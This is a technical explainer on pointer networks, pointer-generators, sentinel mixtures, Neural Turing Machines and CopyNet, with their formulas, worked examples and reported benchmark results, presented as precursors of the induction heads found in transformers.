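# Pointer networks, CopyNet and pointer-generators as precursors of induction heads

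## What copying means in a neural sequence model

A neural sequence model is a neural network that produces text, or another string of symbols, one item at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every item that could come next. The model copies when it produces an item because that item appears in the input or in the earlier text. A translation system does this when it reproduces a surname unchanged, and a language model does it when it continues a program with a variable name from the top of the file. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of text for training language models, about 60% of tokens (words or pieces of words) appear earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. That figure is an upper limit on the share of tokens that copying could supply, since it includes words like "the" that a model can often predict without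 looking back.

Between 2015 and 2017, researchers gave sequence models special components for copying. A pointer network, for instance, chooses a position in its input as its output. These designs largely fell out of favour once the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, became standard. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) analysed small transformers and described the induction head, a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. Researchers designed the earlier components to copy, whereas the models with induction heads learned to copy during ordinary training. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters.

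### Tokens, scores and the fixed vocabulary

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list, the vocabulary. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "thanks for all the" might become 5, 4000, 10532, 2224. Each number is the index of a row in a table of learned vectors, and that row is the token's embedding. The network uses the embeddings to compute another vector at each position, the hidden state, which holds information about the token there and its surroundings. In a recurrent network, the usual kind before 2017, the hidden state at position $t$ depends on the current token and the previous hidden state: $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$.

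To predict the next token, the model compares the hidden state with a learned output vector $w_v$ for every entry $v$ in the vocabulary $V$. The comparison yields one score per entry, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(w_v^\top h_t)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(w_u^\top h_t)}$$

With three entries and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always sum to one.

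The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so every extra word adds computation to every prediction. *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Sutskever and colleagues, 2014) reports that translation systems of the time therefore often kept only the 30,000 to 80,000 most frequent words of each language. Any other word was out-of-vocabulary. It had no vector $w_v$ and therefore no score, so the model could not write it. The single placeholder "unk" replaced all such words.

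Limited vocabularies caused the most visible errors in names. Luong and colleagues' network translated the opening of one English sentence, "The ecotax portico in Pont-de-Buis", as "Le unk de unk à unk". With their French vocabulary of 40,000 words, the reference translations in their test set averaged 1.33 unknown words per sentence. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) used 30,000 words per language. Its best model scored 36.15 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, on sentences without unknown words, but only 28.45 on all sentences. Even if sentences without rare words are easier, that can't be the main reason for the gap, because the score of Moses, an older phrase-based system, fell only from 35.63 to 33.30 on the same two sets.

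Luong and colleagues trained the network to output, in place of each unknown word, a placeholder that pointed to the matching source word. The placeholder gave that word's relative position, up to seven places away in either direction, and a word-alignment program supplied the matches for training. The copying took place outside the network, in a separate program that looked up the source word in a dictionary and copied it unchanged if the dictionary had no entry. This method raised BLEU by as much as 2.8 points, and by 4.8 on the 500 sentences with the most unknown words.

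Subword vocabularies removed much of the problem in a different way. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) proposed splitting rare words into smaller units with byte-pair encoding, which builds a fixed vocabulary of character sequences of varying length. A model with such a vocabulary can spell words that never occurred in its training data. When Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, they used vocabularies of 32,000 and about 37,000 subword units. By then, the original practical case for a copying component had weakened. Copying remained useful because a model that can spell any name still has to produce the right one, which often appears only in the input. A name that a pointer could once copy in a single step may now span several tokens, which the model has to copy in order.

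### Attention in an encoder-decoder model

The translation systems above are encoder-decoder models: one network, the encoder, reads the source sentence, and a second, the decoder, writes the output. In the earliest versions the encoder squeezed the whole source into one vector of fixed length. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, especially for long sentences, and introduced attention to get round it. Their encoder keeps a hidden state $h_j$ for every source position $j$. Before writing output word $t$, the decoder, whose own state is $s_{t-1}$, goes through three steps:

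$$e_{tj} = a(s_{t-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(e_{tj})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{tk})}, \qquad c_t = \sum_j \alpha_{tj} h_j$$

The function $a$, a small neural network, scores how well each source position fits the word the decoder is about to produce. A softmax over source positions, rather than vocabulary entries, turns the scores into attention weights. The decoder uses $c_t$, the sum of the source states weighted by attention, to predict the next word. The model learns the scoring function together with its other parameters, without labels showing which source word corresponds to which output word. In one example, it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", with its attention moving first to "Area" and then back one word at a time. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised BLEU from 17.82 to 26.75.

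Attention of this kind finds the right place in the source but does not copy from it. If the decoder puts nearly all its weight on "Pont-de-Buis", it receives a vector, and it still chooses its output with a softmax over the fixed vocabulary, which has no entry for the name. Durrett's lecture slides *Seq2seq II* list this difficulty and add that, even for a word in the vocabulary, attention and the recurrent network together have to produce a vector good enough to pick it out.

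The encoder reads the source in both directions and joins the two results, so the state at each position carries information about the neighbouring words as well as the word itself. This matters for copying, and Gu, Lu and colleagues (2016) rely on it in *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* when they use such states to keep track of location.

### The decoder-only transformer

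Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer around attention instead of recurrence. The original was an encoder-decoder model for translation, but most later language models have kept only the decoder. A decoder-only transformer treats everything, including a question and its answer, as a single sequence and predicts each next token from the tokens before it. While it processes one position, a mask sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity. The softmax turns those scores into weights of zero, so the model can't use later tokens.

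Its basic unit of attention is the attention head. From the vector $x_i$ at each position, a head computes a query (what this position is looking for), a key (what the position offers to a search) and a value (what it will pass on if another position attends to it), each by multiplying $x_i$ by a learned matrix. Position $i$ then attends to position $j$ with weight $A_{ij}$, and the head outputs a weighted sum of values:

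$$A_{ij} = \underset{j \le i}{\operatorname{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \operatorname{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that maps the result back to the length of $x_i$. Bahdanau and colleagues used the same steps of score, softmax and weighted sum, but here the sequence attends to itself. Each layer runs several heads in parallel. The standard 2017 model had eight heads per layer and six decoder layers.

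Comparing queries with keys ignores word order unless the vectors contain information about position. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding. They chose this pattern because shifting it by a fixed number of places is a linear operation, which they thought would make it easy for a head to learn to attend by relative position. The simplest such head always attends to the previous position, and it is important for copying.

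Heads pass results to one another through a running sum at each position, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding. Each head and each feedforward layer (a small network that works on one position at a time) reads from it and adds its output back in. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the current position into logits over the vocabulary. Heads are the only components that move information between positions, so any copying in a decoder-only transformer has to pass through them. Heads in the same layer all read the same version of the stream, so a head can build on another's output only if it is in a later layer. Elhage and colleagues also point out that where a head attends is separable from what it moves, so researchers can study the two independently.

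### Five questions for any copier

In the four-token text A B C A, B followed the first A, so the rule is to predict B next. In encoder-decoder form, the source is A B C, the output so far is A, and the prediction is again B. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write the general rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B] and stress that it holds for any A and B. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the rule favours "sat".

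A model can also predict B after A without copying, by using word pairs stored in its weights. For example, it can learn from training data that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A test with arbitrary tokens for A, B and C can distinguish the two methods, because stored word pairs don't help there and the copying rule still works.

Even in this tiny example, a copying mechanism has to settle five things.

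1. What counts as a match? The current A has to find the earlier A, and the simplest criterion is that the two tokens are identical. That is sometimes too strict. Elhage and colleagues note that a tokenizer may treat "Ralph" as one token after a space and as two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. It can also be too loose: *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the case of "the", which may precede many different nouns in one text, so that an earlier "the" is a poor guide to the next word. A copier can match on a longer stretch, or on similarity of meaning instead of identity.

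2. How does the copier make the one-step shift? The match is at position 1, but the token to copy is at position 2. A mechanism that copied from the place where it found the match would output A. It can find position 1 and then move on by one. Alternatively, the vector at position 2 can already contain the information that A came just before, in which case a search for A leads straight to B.

3. What does it carry over? Suppose attention puts a weight of 0.9 on B and 0.1 on C. The mechanism may carry over a blend of the two vectors, as ordinary attention does, or it may treat the weights themselves as probabilities of the two tokens.

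4. How does the copied material reach the output? If the weights serve directly as output probabilities, B can come out even when it has no entry in the vocabulary. If the material instead goes into a vector that the model turns into logits, it can only raise the score of tokens that the vocabulary already contains.

5. When should the model copy at all? Change the text to A B C D, and there is no earlier D to find. Attention weights still sum to one, so they have to go somewhere. Gu and colleagues thought that a model needs new machinery to settle when to copy, and one solution is a gate, a quantity that sets how much of each prediction comes from copying and how much from the vocabulary. Another is a default position, a place where attention can rest with little effect on the output. The attention heads that Elhage and colleagues studied often use the first token of the text in this way.

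## Pointer networks and pointer-generators: attention weights as the output

The translation systems described above use attention weights only to blend source states into a vector. In 2015 researchers began to use the weights as output probabilities. If attention puts a weight of 0.9 on the source word "Pont-de-Buis", the model outputs "Pont-de-Buis" with probability 0.9. Attention weights used this way form a pointer distribution.

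*Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between ordinary attention and a pointer distribution with an example from earlier work. If attention falls equally on "January" and "March", ordinary attention averages their two vectors, and the average may lie closest to "February", which is not in the input. A pointer distribution gives "January" and "March" a probability of one half each and "February" zero.

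### Pointer networks

*Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) starts from geometry problems whose answer is a list of input items. In the convex hull problem, the input is a set of $n$ points in the plane, and the answer is a list of the corners of the smallest convex polygon that encloses them all. Each item in the answer is a number from 1 to $n$, so there are 10 possible values with 10 points and 500 with 500 points.

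An ordinary softmax cannot handle this because its list of outputs is fixed before training. A model built for 10 points has no entry for "point 11", so each value of $n$ needs its own model. Ordinary attention doesn't help, because it improves the output layer's input but doesn't change the layer's size. A network could output coordinates instead of point numbers, but nothing would make those coordinates match an input point, and Vinyals and colleagues expected them to become blurry over long sequences.

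Their solution was to leave out the last of attention's three steps. With $e_j$ for the encoder's state at input position $j$ and $d_i$ for the decoder's state at output step $i$, the model computes

$$u^i_j = v^\top \tanh(W_1 e_j + W_2 d_i), \qquad p(C_i = j \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1}, \mathcal{P}) = \frac{\exp(u^i_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} \exp(u^i_k)}$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the input and $C_i$ is the position chosen at step $i$. The vector $v$ and the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned, and their sizes do not depend on $n$. Because the softmax runs over input positions, the set of possible outputs grows and shrinks with the input. The decoder then receives the chosen element, here the coordinates of a point, as its next input. Given the source A B C and the output so far A, a trained pointer network might assign the three positions 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and would then output B.

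Vinyals and colleagues first tried ordinary attention on the convex hull problem. When they inspected the trained model's attention weights, they found that the weights pointed to the correct answer in the input. This led them to design the pointer network, which uses the attention weights themselves as its output.

"Pointer Networks" trained a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network that holds information for longer than a basic one, on a million sets of random points. An answer counted as exact if it described the correct polygon. The paper also measured the share of the true hull's area that the answer covered.

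| Model | Points in training | Points in test | Exact hulls | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 50 | 1.9% | failed |
| LSTM with attention | 50 | 50 | 38.9% | 99.7% |
| Pointer network | 50 | 50 | 72.6% | 99.9% |
| Pointer network | 5–50 | 5 | 92.0% | 99.6% |
| Pointer network | 5–50 | 50 | 69.6% | 99.9% |
| Pointer network | 5–50 | 100 | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Pointer network | 5–50 | 200 | 22.1% | 99.9% |
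| Pointer network | 5–50 | 500 | 1.3% | 99.2% |

("Failed" means that more than 1% of the answers were polygons that crossed themselves.)

The second and third rows are the most informative comparison. Both models search the input in the same way, but using the weights as the output nearly doubled the number of exact answers. The lower rows show one model working on inputs ten times longer than any it had trained on, which neither of the other two could attempt. The area figures overstate how well it did, because a polygon that misses a corner can still cover almost all of the area. *Learning Geometric Combinatorial Optimization Problems using Self-attention and Domain Knowledge* (2021) shows a 50-point case in which a pointer network's polygon used points not on the hull and still covered 99.93% of the area.

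The other two problems were harder. A Delaunay triangulation joins points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. The pointer network got 80.7% of these triangulations exactly right with 5 points, 22.6% with 10 and none with 50, although 52.8% of its triangles with 50 points were correct. The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A network trained on optimal tours of 5 to 20 cities produced tours with an average length of 3.88 for 20 cities, against an optimum of 3.83. For 50 cities its average was 7.66, compared with 5.79 for a standard approximate algorithm. The search procedure considered only valid tours. Without that rule, the network sometimes visited a city twice or left one out, because the pointer guarantees only that each output is an input item, not that the outputs together form a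 valid answer. Above 20 cities, at least 10% of the problems would have ended with no valid tour.

By design, every output of a pointer network is a copy of something in the input, and the attention weights are the output probabilities. Training on examples that give the right position at every step teaches the network which position to choose. The network must always copy, which Gulcehre, Ahn and colleagues (2016) describe in *Pointing the Unknown Words* as its main limitation, since a translation or a summary needs many words that the source does not contain.

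### The pointer-generator

*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) combined a pointer with an ordinary vocabulary to summarize news articles. Its starting point was an encoder-decoder model with attention and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. This model's summary of an article about Muhammadu Buhari's election as president of Nigeria began "UNK UNK says" because neither of his names was in the vocabulary. The model also replaced "thwart" with "destabilize", so in the summary the new administration was confident of destabilizing Nigeria's economy. "Thwart" was in the vocabulary but was too rare for the model to have learned to use it reliably.

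At step $t$, this baseline already computes attention weights $a^t_i$ over the source positions, a context vector $h^*_t$ (the weighted sum of source states) and a vocabulary distribution $P_{\text{vocab}}$. The pointer-generator adds a single number between 0 and 1, which serves as the gate:

$$p_{\text{gen}} = \sigma(w_{h^*}^\top h^*_t + w_s^\top s_t + w_x^\top x_t + b_{\text{ptr}})$$

Here $s_t$ is the decoder's state, $x_t$ is its current input (the embedding of the previous summary word), the $w$ vectors and $b_{\text{ptr}}$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

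To derive the final distribution, imagine choosing a word in two stages. With probability $p_{\text{gen}}$, draw a word from the vocabulary distribution. Otherwise, draw a source position $i$ with probability $a^t_i$ and write whatever word stands there. A word $w$ can come out by the first route, or by the second through any of the positions that hold it. Let $m_t(w)$ be the total attention on all the positions that hold $w$. Adding up the possibilities gives

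$$m_t(w) = \sum_{i:\, w_i = w} a^t_i, \qquad P(w) = (1 - p_{\text{gen}})\, m_t(w) + p_{\text{gen}}\, P_{\text{vocab}}(w)$$

The model computes the sum for every word in the vocabulary, the article or both, without carrying out the random choice. See and colleagues added up the weights of each repeated word because they found that the model spread its attention over several occurrences of a word while copying it.

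Suppose the next word of the summary should be "buhari", which is outside the vocabulary but occurs three times in the article. Let the attention weights on the three occurrences be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and let $p_{\text{gen}}$ be 0.3. The vocabulary distribution gives the name zero, so

$$P(\text{buhari}) = 0.7 \times (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.56$$

Suppose also that the vocabulary distribution gives "he" 0.4 and that "he" gets no attention, so its probability is $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$. A word can also get probability from both distributions. If "nigeria" has 0.1 from the vocabulary and 0.05 from attention, its probability is $0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.065$. If the gate were 0.9 instead, "buhari" would fall to 0.08 and "he" would rise to 0.36, so the same attention weights would lead to a different word.

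The training loss is $-\log P(w)$ for the correct word, about 0.58 in the first case and 2.53 in the second. The training data has no labels for when to copy. When the correct word is outside the vocabulary, the only ways to reduce the loss are to lower $p_{\text{gen}}$ and to move attention onto the word's occurrences. When the word is missing from the article, the loss falls only with a higher $p_{\text{gen}}$ or more probability on the word in the vocabulary distribution. For a word like "the", which both routes can supply, the loss depends only on the total, not on how much each route contributes. The architecture fixes the two routes and the rule for adding them, while training determines the attention weights and the gate. The pointer mechanism adds only 1,153 parameters to about 21.5 million, partly because the weights that build the context vector also serve as the pointer distribution.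 CopyNet, from the previous year, computes separate scores for copying and puts them in one softmax with the vocabulary, so it needs no gate.

### Coverage

The pointer-generator fixed the names and the false details but often repeated itself. See and colleagues dealt with this by keeping a record of where attention had already been. The coverage vector adds up the attention weights of all earlier steps:

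$$c^t = \sum_{t'=0}^{t-1} a^{t'}$$

The model uses it in two ways. First, $c^t_i$ becomes an extra input to the function that scores source position $i$, so the score can depend on how much attention that position has already received. Second, a coverage loss penalizes overlap between the current attention and the record:

$$\text{covloss}_t = \sum_i \min(a^t_i, c^t_i)$$

Suppose the first step put weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 on three source words. If the second step uses 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the coverage loss is $0.8 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.9$. If attention instead shifts to the third word, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is 0.1. Unlike coverage losses in translation, this one doesn't penalize a model for giving some source words little attention, because a summary is supposed to skip most of the article.

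See and colleagues had hoped the model would learn by itself to avoid places it had already read, but the extra input had no noticeable effect without the loss. Using coverage from the beginning of training also failed, because it interfered with the main objective. They therefore trained the pointer-generator first and added coverage for a final 3,000 steps, about 1% of the training time, which removed nearly all the repetition.

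### Scores on CNN/Daily Mail

The test used 11,490 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a summary of a few sentences. ROUGE compares a generated summary with this reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts the words they share, ROUGE-2 counts the word pairs they share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words they share.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention baseline, 150,000 words | 30.49 | 11.17 | 28.08 |
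| Attention baseline, 50,000 words | 31.33 | 11.81 | 28.83 |
| Pointer-generator, 50,000 words | 36.44 | 15.66 | 33.42 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |
| First three sentences of the article | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |

Tripling the baseline's vocabulary didn't raise its scores, but adding the pointer raised ROUGE-1 by about five points. Missing vocabulary entries therefore can't have been the whole problem. Even when a rare word is in the vocabulary, the model has to learn a good vector for it from a few examples, unless it can copy the word from the source.

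As the last row shows, taking the article's first three sentences as the summary scored higher than any of the neural models that See and colleagues built. They pointed out that news articles put the important facts first, and that ROUGE gives higher scores to summaries that keep the original wording. Both favour copying, so a gain in ROUGE on this collection is weak evidence of better summarizing.

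According to *Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020), the pointer-generator with coverage led the field from 2017 until transformer models overtook it. Its copy mechanism lasted longer. In *May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2021) called it the de facto standard for summarization, question answering and writing reports from tables of data.

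### How much the pointer-generator copied

During training, the average of $p_{\text{gen}}$ rose from about 0.30 to 0.53, so by the end the vocabulary supplied about half of each prediction on average. When the trained model wrote its own summaries, the average fell to 0.17. See and colleagues attribute the difference to the decoder's input. In training, the decoder receives the previous word of the human summary at every step, and that word often departs from the article. At test time it receives its own previous word, and once it has copied one word, the easiest continuation is the next word of the same article sentence.

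The final model copied whole article sentences 35% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the human reference summaries. Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, measured how many runs of consecutive words in the released model's summaries also occurred in the article. With coverage, 28.72% of 25-word runs were exact copies. Without coverage the overlap was lower, which suggests that coverage raised the scores partly by encouraging more copying. Weber and colleagues then penalized summaries whose average gate value was too low, without retraining the model. The share of copied 25-word runs dropped to 3.93%, and ROUGE-1 fell from 38.82 to 36.22. The heavy copying was therefore partly due to how the model searched for its output, since the same weights could produce summaries with much less of it.

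Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, found that the gate, $p_{\text{gen}}$, does not measure how much of the text is new. Across every token that the released model wrote, the gate averaged 0.204, but for tokens that ended a sentence it averaged 0.915. Full stops made up 5% of the tokens but 22% of the gate's total. The model used its vocabulary mostly to cut a copied sentence short or to join two copied pieces. Even then, the result was not always new, since 52% of the five-token runs that ended in a full stop or similar mark also appeared in the article. The gate shows which route supplied the probability, but the vocabulary route can supply the same word that copying would have.

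Training data had a large effect on the gate. Wilber and colleagues trained the same architecture on XSum, where the summary is the article's opening sentence and the input is the rest of the article, so copying rarely works. The average $p_{\text{gen}}$ on XSum was 0.828, and the model copied mainly names and quotations. The researchers also made the first model copy less by raising the minimum value of its gate. With a minimum of 0.75, its summary of an article about the footballer Raheem Sterling replaced "contract" with "deal", but also credited him with three goals in one sentence and six in another. With copying switched off, the summary opened with "man utd face manchester city in the premier league on saturday", which was unrelated to the article. Most of the model's accuracy came from copying, and the vocabulary route had not learned to write accurate summaries without it.

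The formula for $P(w)$ does not connect one copied word to the next. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Copying Networks*, argued that a model that makes a new choice at every word may stop copying in the middle of a phrase or insert a stray word. In the headline data they studied, 57.7% of the summary words came from the source, and about half of those appeared in runs of two or more. Their model uses one pointer for the start of a phrase and another for its end, and copies the whole phrase. The long copied runs in the CNN/Daily Mail summaries show that a word-by-word copier can learn to continue where it left off. It has to learn this from data because its design does not include a rule for moving to the next source word.

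### A gate trained with labels

A year before the pointer-generator, Gulcehre and colleagues combined a pointer with a vocabulary using a different kind of gate. Their pointer softmax has two output layers, one over a shortlist of frequent words and one over source positions. A small network called the switch computes the probability $d_t$ of using the shortlist. The model multiplies the shortlist probabilities by $d_t$ and the position probabilities by $1 - d_t$, then picks the largest single entry across both layers.

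The pointer softmax outputs the word with the highest single probability from either route, without adding the probabilities of a word that appears in both. Suppose that, after the multiplication, "nigeria" has 0.30 from the shortlist and 0.30 from its position in the source, while "africa" has 0.35 from the shortlist. The pointer softmax outputs "africa". A model that sums the routes, as the pointer-generator does, gives "nigeria" 0.60 and outputs it instead.

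The more important difference is that Gulcehre and colleagues trained the switch with the correct choice labeled at every step. For English-to-French translation, they labeled a step "shortlist" if the correct French word was on the shortlist of 30,000 words. If it wasn't, they searched the English sentence for the same word, then for a word that a dictionary listed as its translation, and used the position they found as the pointer's target. For summarization, when a word occurred several times in the source, they chose the first occurrence. The designers thus decide in advance when the network should copy and, during training, from which position. The network learns to predict these choices for new sentences, which have no labels.

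On translation, BLEU rose from 20.19 to 23.76. The ability to copy accounts for only part of this gain, because the labels, made with a dictionary's help, also trained the attention weights to match corresponding words. Gulcehre and colleagues described the labels as hints that guide attention, and used this to explain why the model learned faster. On headline writing, ROUGE-1 rose only slightly, from 34.87 to 35.19. This is unsurprising, since their procedure found only 2.7 words to point at per 100 training examples. A version that pointed at names had 161 per 100 but gained no more, from 34.89 to 35.11. The researchers suspected that replacing each name with a number shared by all documents, as they did when preparing the data, had already removed the difficulty that copying was meant to solve.

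Labels make the gate predictable, but a gate trained to copy only unknown words will not copy "thwart", which was in the vocabulary and still came out wrong. See and colleagues therefore trained the gate without labels. Choi and colleagues later brought labels back. They trained the gate to copy only words outside the vocabulary, but still trained the attention to find every source word that the correct text used. They tested this on generating basketball reports from tables of statistics. Of the facts that an automatic checker extracted from the reports, 95.4% agreed with the table, compared with 87.1% for a pointer-generator on the same underlying network. BLEU fell from 16.3 to 14.2. They also changed the rest of the training loss, so the gain in accuracy can't be attributed to the labels alone.

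### The sentinel: pointing into a language model's own past

The models so far copy from a separate source. Merity and colleagues applied a pointer to plain language modelling, where the model can copy only from the preceding text. Their recurrent network predicts the next word from its latest hidden state, as usual, and the pointer attends over the last $L = 100$ words.

The latest hidden state can't serve directly as the search query. Its product with itself would be large, and the most recent word would nearly always win. The model therefore first computes a query $q = \tanh(W h_{N-1} + b)$ and scores each word in the window by $z_i = q^\top h_i$. It then adds one more candidate to the softmax, a learned vector $s$ called the sentinel:

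$$(a_1, \dots, a_L,\, g) = \operatorname{softmax}(z_1, \dots, z_L,\, q^\top s)$$

The name comes from programming, where a sentinel is a dummy item at the end of a list that stops a search when nothing matches. The weight $g$ that falls on it is the gate, and the vocabulary softmax receives exactly that share of the prediction:

$$p(w) = g\, p_{\text{vocab}}(w) + \sum_{i:\, w_i = w} a_i$$

In the text A B C A, the four positions might get weights of 0.02, 0.70, 0.03 and 0.05, leaving 0.20 for the sentinel, which acts as a gate on the vocabulary softmax. If that softmax gives B a probability of 0.1, then $p(\text{B}) = 0.20 \times 0.1 + 0.70 = 0.72$. After A B C D, there is no earlier D to match, so a well-trained model would put most of the weight on the sentinel as the default position and predict mostly from the vocabulary softmax.

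The pointer-generator uses a separate formula to compute the gate from the decoder's state, the context vector and the previous word. Merity and colleagues argued that a fixed-size hidden state can't keep track of which hundred words are still in the window. The sentinel avoids this problem because it is scored alongside those words and gets the most weight when none of them scores well. The designers choose the window, the extra candidate and the rule for combining the two routes, while the query, the sentinel vector and the network's states are learned in training, without labels for when to copy. Godey and Artzi, who brought pointers back in present-day transformers in 2026, use a sentinel together with a second gate in the vocabulary softmax.

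Researchers usually report language modelling results as perplexity. A perplexity of 70 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 70 equally likely words, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, the sentinel model reached 70.9 with 21 million parameters. The same recurrent network without a pointer scored 80.6 with 20 million, and the best earlier model in the comparison scored 71.3 with 32 million. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles that Merity and colleagues released with the paper, adding the pointer lowered perplexity from 100.9 to 80.8. A better-tuned network without a pointer scored 96.3, so about 15 points is a fairer estimate of the benefit. Much larger models have long since reached lower perplexities.

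The gains came from words already in the vocabulary. Both datasets replace every out-of-vocabulary word with a placeholder, so the vocabulary softmax could have produced any word that the pointer did. Pointing helped most with rare words, but it also helped with fairly common ones. The model relied on it for names such as "Rosenthal", which occurs three times in the training text, as well as for "billion" and units of measurement that had appeared shortly before.

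Two of the published examples show what the pointer had learned to match. In one, the model had just read "gen." and had to predict "noriega". The pointer went back 97 words to an earlier "gen." and proposed the name that had followed it, "douglas". This was wrong, but it is what the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] gives. In the other, the text read "mr." and the pointer correctly picked "rosenthal" from "bruce rosenthal", 65 words earlier. Since "mr." and "bruce" are different words, the match must have rested on something broader, such as the position of a surname or the identity of the speaker. The design required only that the model look back and compare states, each of which already reflected the words before it, and did not specify either kind of match.

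Copying also helped models with subword vocabularies. Gusev (2019), in *Importance of Copying Mechanism for News Headline Generation*, trained subword models to generate Russian headlines, with and without CopyNet's copying component. On articles from the news agency that supplied the training data, a 10-million-parameter model with copying and a 25-million-parameter model without it both averaged 33.6 across three ROUGE scores. On articles from a different outlet, the model with copying scored 20.3 and the larger model without it scored 15.9.

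## CopyNet and the neural cache: finding an earlier match and moving one step on

The pointer-generator has no component for moving from a matching word to the word after it, so its attention has to learn to find the right position directly. A few designs from the same years come closer to the rule "find an earlier occurrence of the last word, then take the word that followed it". The Neural Turing Machine performs the one-step shift as a separate operation. CopyNet tells the decoder where the last word appeared in the input, and the decoder learns the shift during training. The neural cache stores each word with the state that came just before it, so a lookup needs no shift.

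### The Neural Turing Machine

In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a neural network, the controller, to a memory of numbered rows, each holding a vector. The controller can write to the memory and read from it at every step. Reading works like ordinary attention, with the rows in place of source states.

To set the weights, the machine first searches by content. The controller produces a key vector $k$, and the machine compares it with every row $M(i)$:

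$$w^c(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, K[k, M(i)])}{\sum_j \exp(\beta\, K[k, M(j)])}$$

Here $K$ is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the best match. A gate $g$ between 0 and 1 then mixes these weights with those from the previous step, $w^g = g\, w^c + (1-g)\, w_{\text{prev}}$. With $g = 1$ the machine uses only the new search, and with $g = 0$ it continues from where it last read.

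After that comes the shift. The controller outputs a probability $s$ for each allowed offset, such as $-1$, $0$ and $+1$, and the machine moves the weights by those offsets:

$$\tilde{w}(i) = \sum_j w^g(j)\, s(i - j)$$

The rows form a circle, so a shift past the last row leads back to the first. An uncertain shift blurs the weights, so the machine finally raises each of them to a power $\gamma \ge 1$ and rescales them to sum to one. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) compares the content search to attention and the shift to the way a classical Turing machine moves along its tape.

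Suppose three rows hold A, B and C, and a search for A gives them weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The controller gives the offset $+1$ a weight of 0.9 and the offset $0$ a weight of 0.1. The new weight on B is $0.9 \times 0.90 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.815$, and sharpening with $\gamma = 2$ raises it to about 0.97, so the machine reads mostly B after searching for A.

Graves and colleagues tested this ability with a task called associative recall. They showed the network a list of two to six items, each made of three random six-bit vectors, then repeated one item and asked for the one that followed it. This is the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B], with items in place of tokens. The machine got close to zero error within about 30,000 training lists, while an LSTM without the memory had not done so after a million. One version, trained on lists of at most six items, was still nearly perfect on lists of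 12.

When the researchers inspected the memory, they found that the controller wrote a compressed summary of each item into a row at the end of that item, and wrote the next item into the rows that followed. When the query arrived, the controller computed the same summary again, searched for it, and shifted by one row to reach the start of the next item. The controller learned this procedure during training, using search and shift operations that the designers had supplied.

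The Neural Turing Machine also learned to copy whole sequences. It used a content search to jump to the start of the sequence in memory, then moved forward one row at a time. It was trained on sequences of up to 20 random vectors and copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes. At 120 it duplicated one vector, which put everything after it one place out. The LSTM failed soon after 20.

A separate shift is not strictly necessary, because a search by content can also find a location if the rows contain information about their own locations. Graves and colleagues noted this, but in their experiments the built-in shift was essential for some kinds of generalization. CopyNet, two years later, had no shift operation and relied on location information inside the vectors.

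### CopyNet's shared softmax

CopyNet is an encoder-decoder model whose memory is the list of encoder states $h_1, \dots, h_n$, one for each source word. At step $t$, the decoder's state $s_t$ gives a score to every vocabulary entry $v$ and a separate score to every source position $j$:

$$\psi_g(v) = w_v^\top s_t, \qquad \psi_c(j) = \tanh(h_j^\top W_c)\, s_t$$

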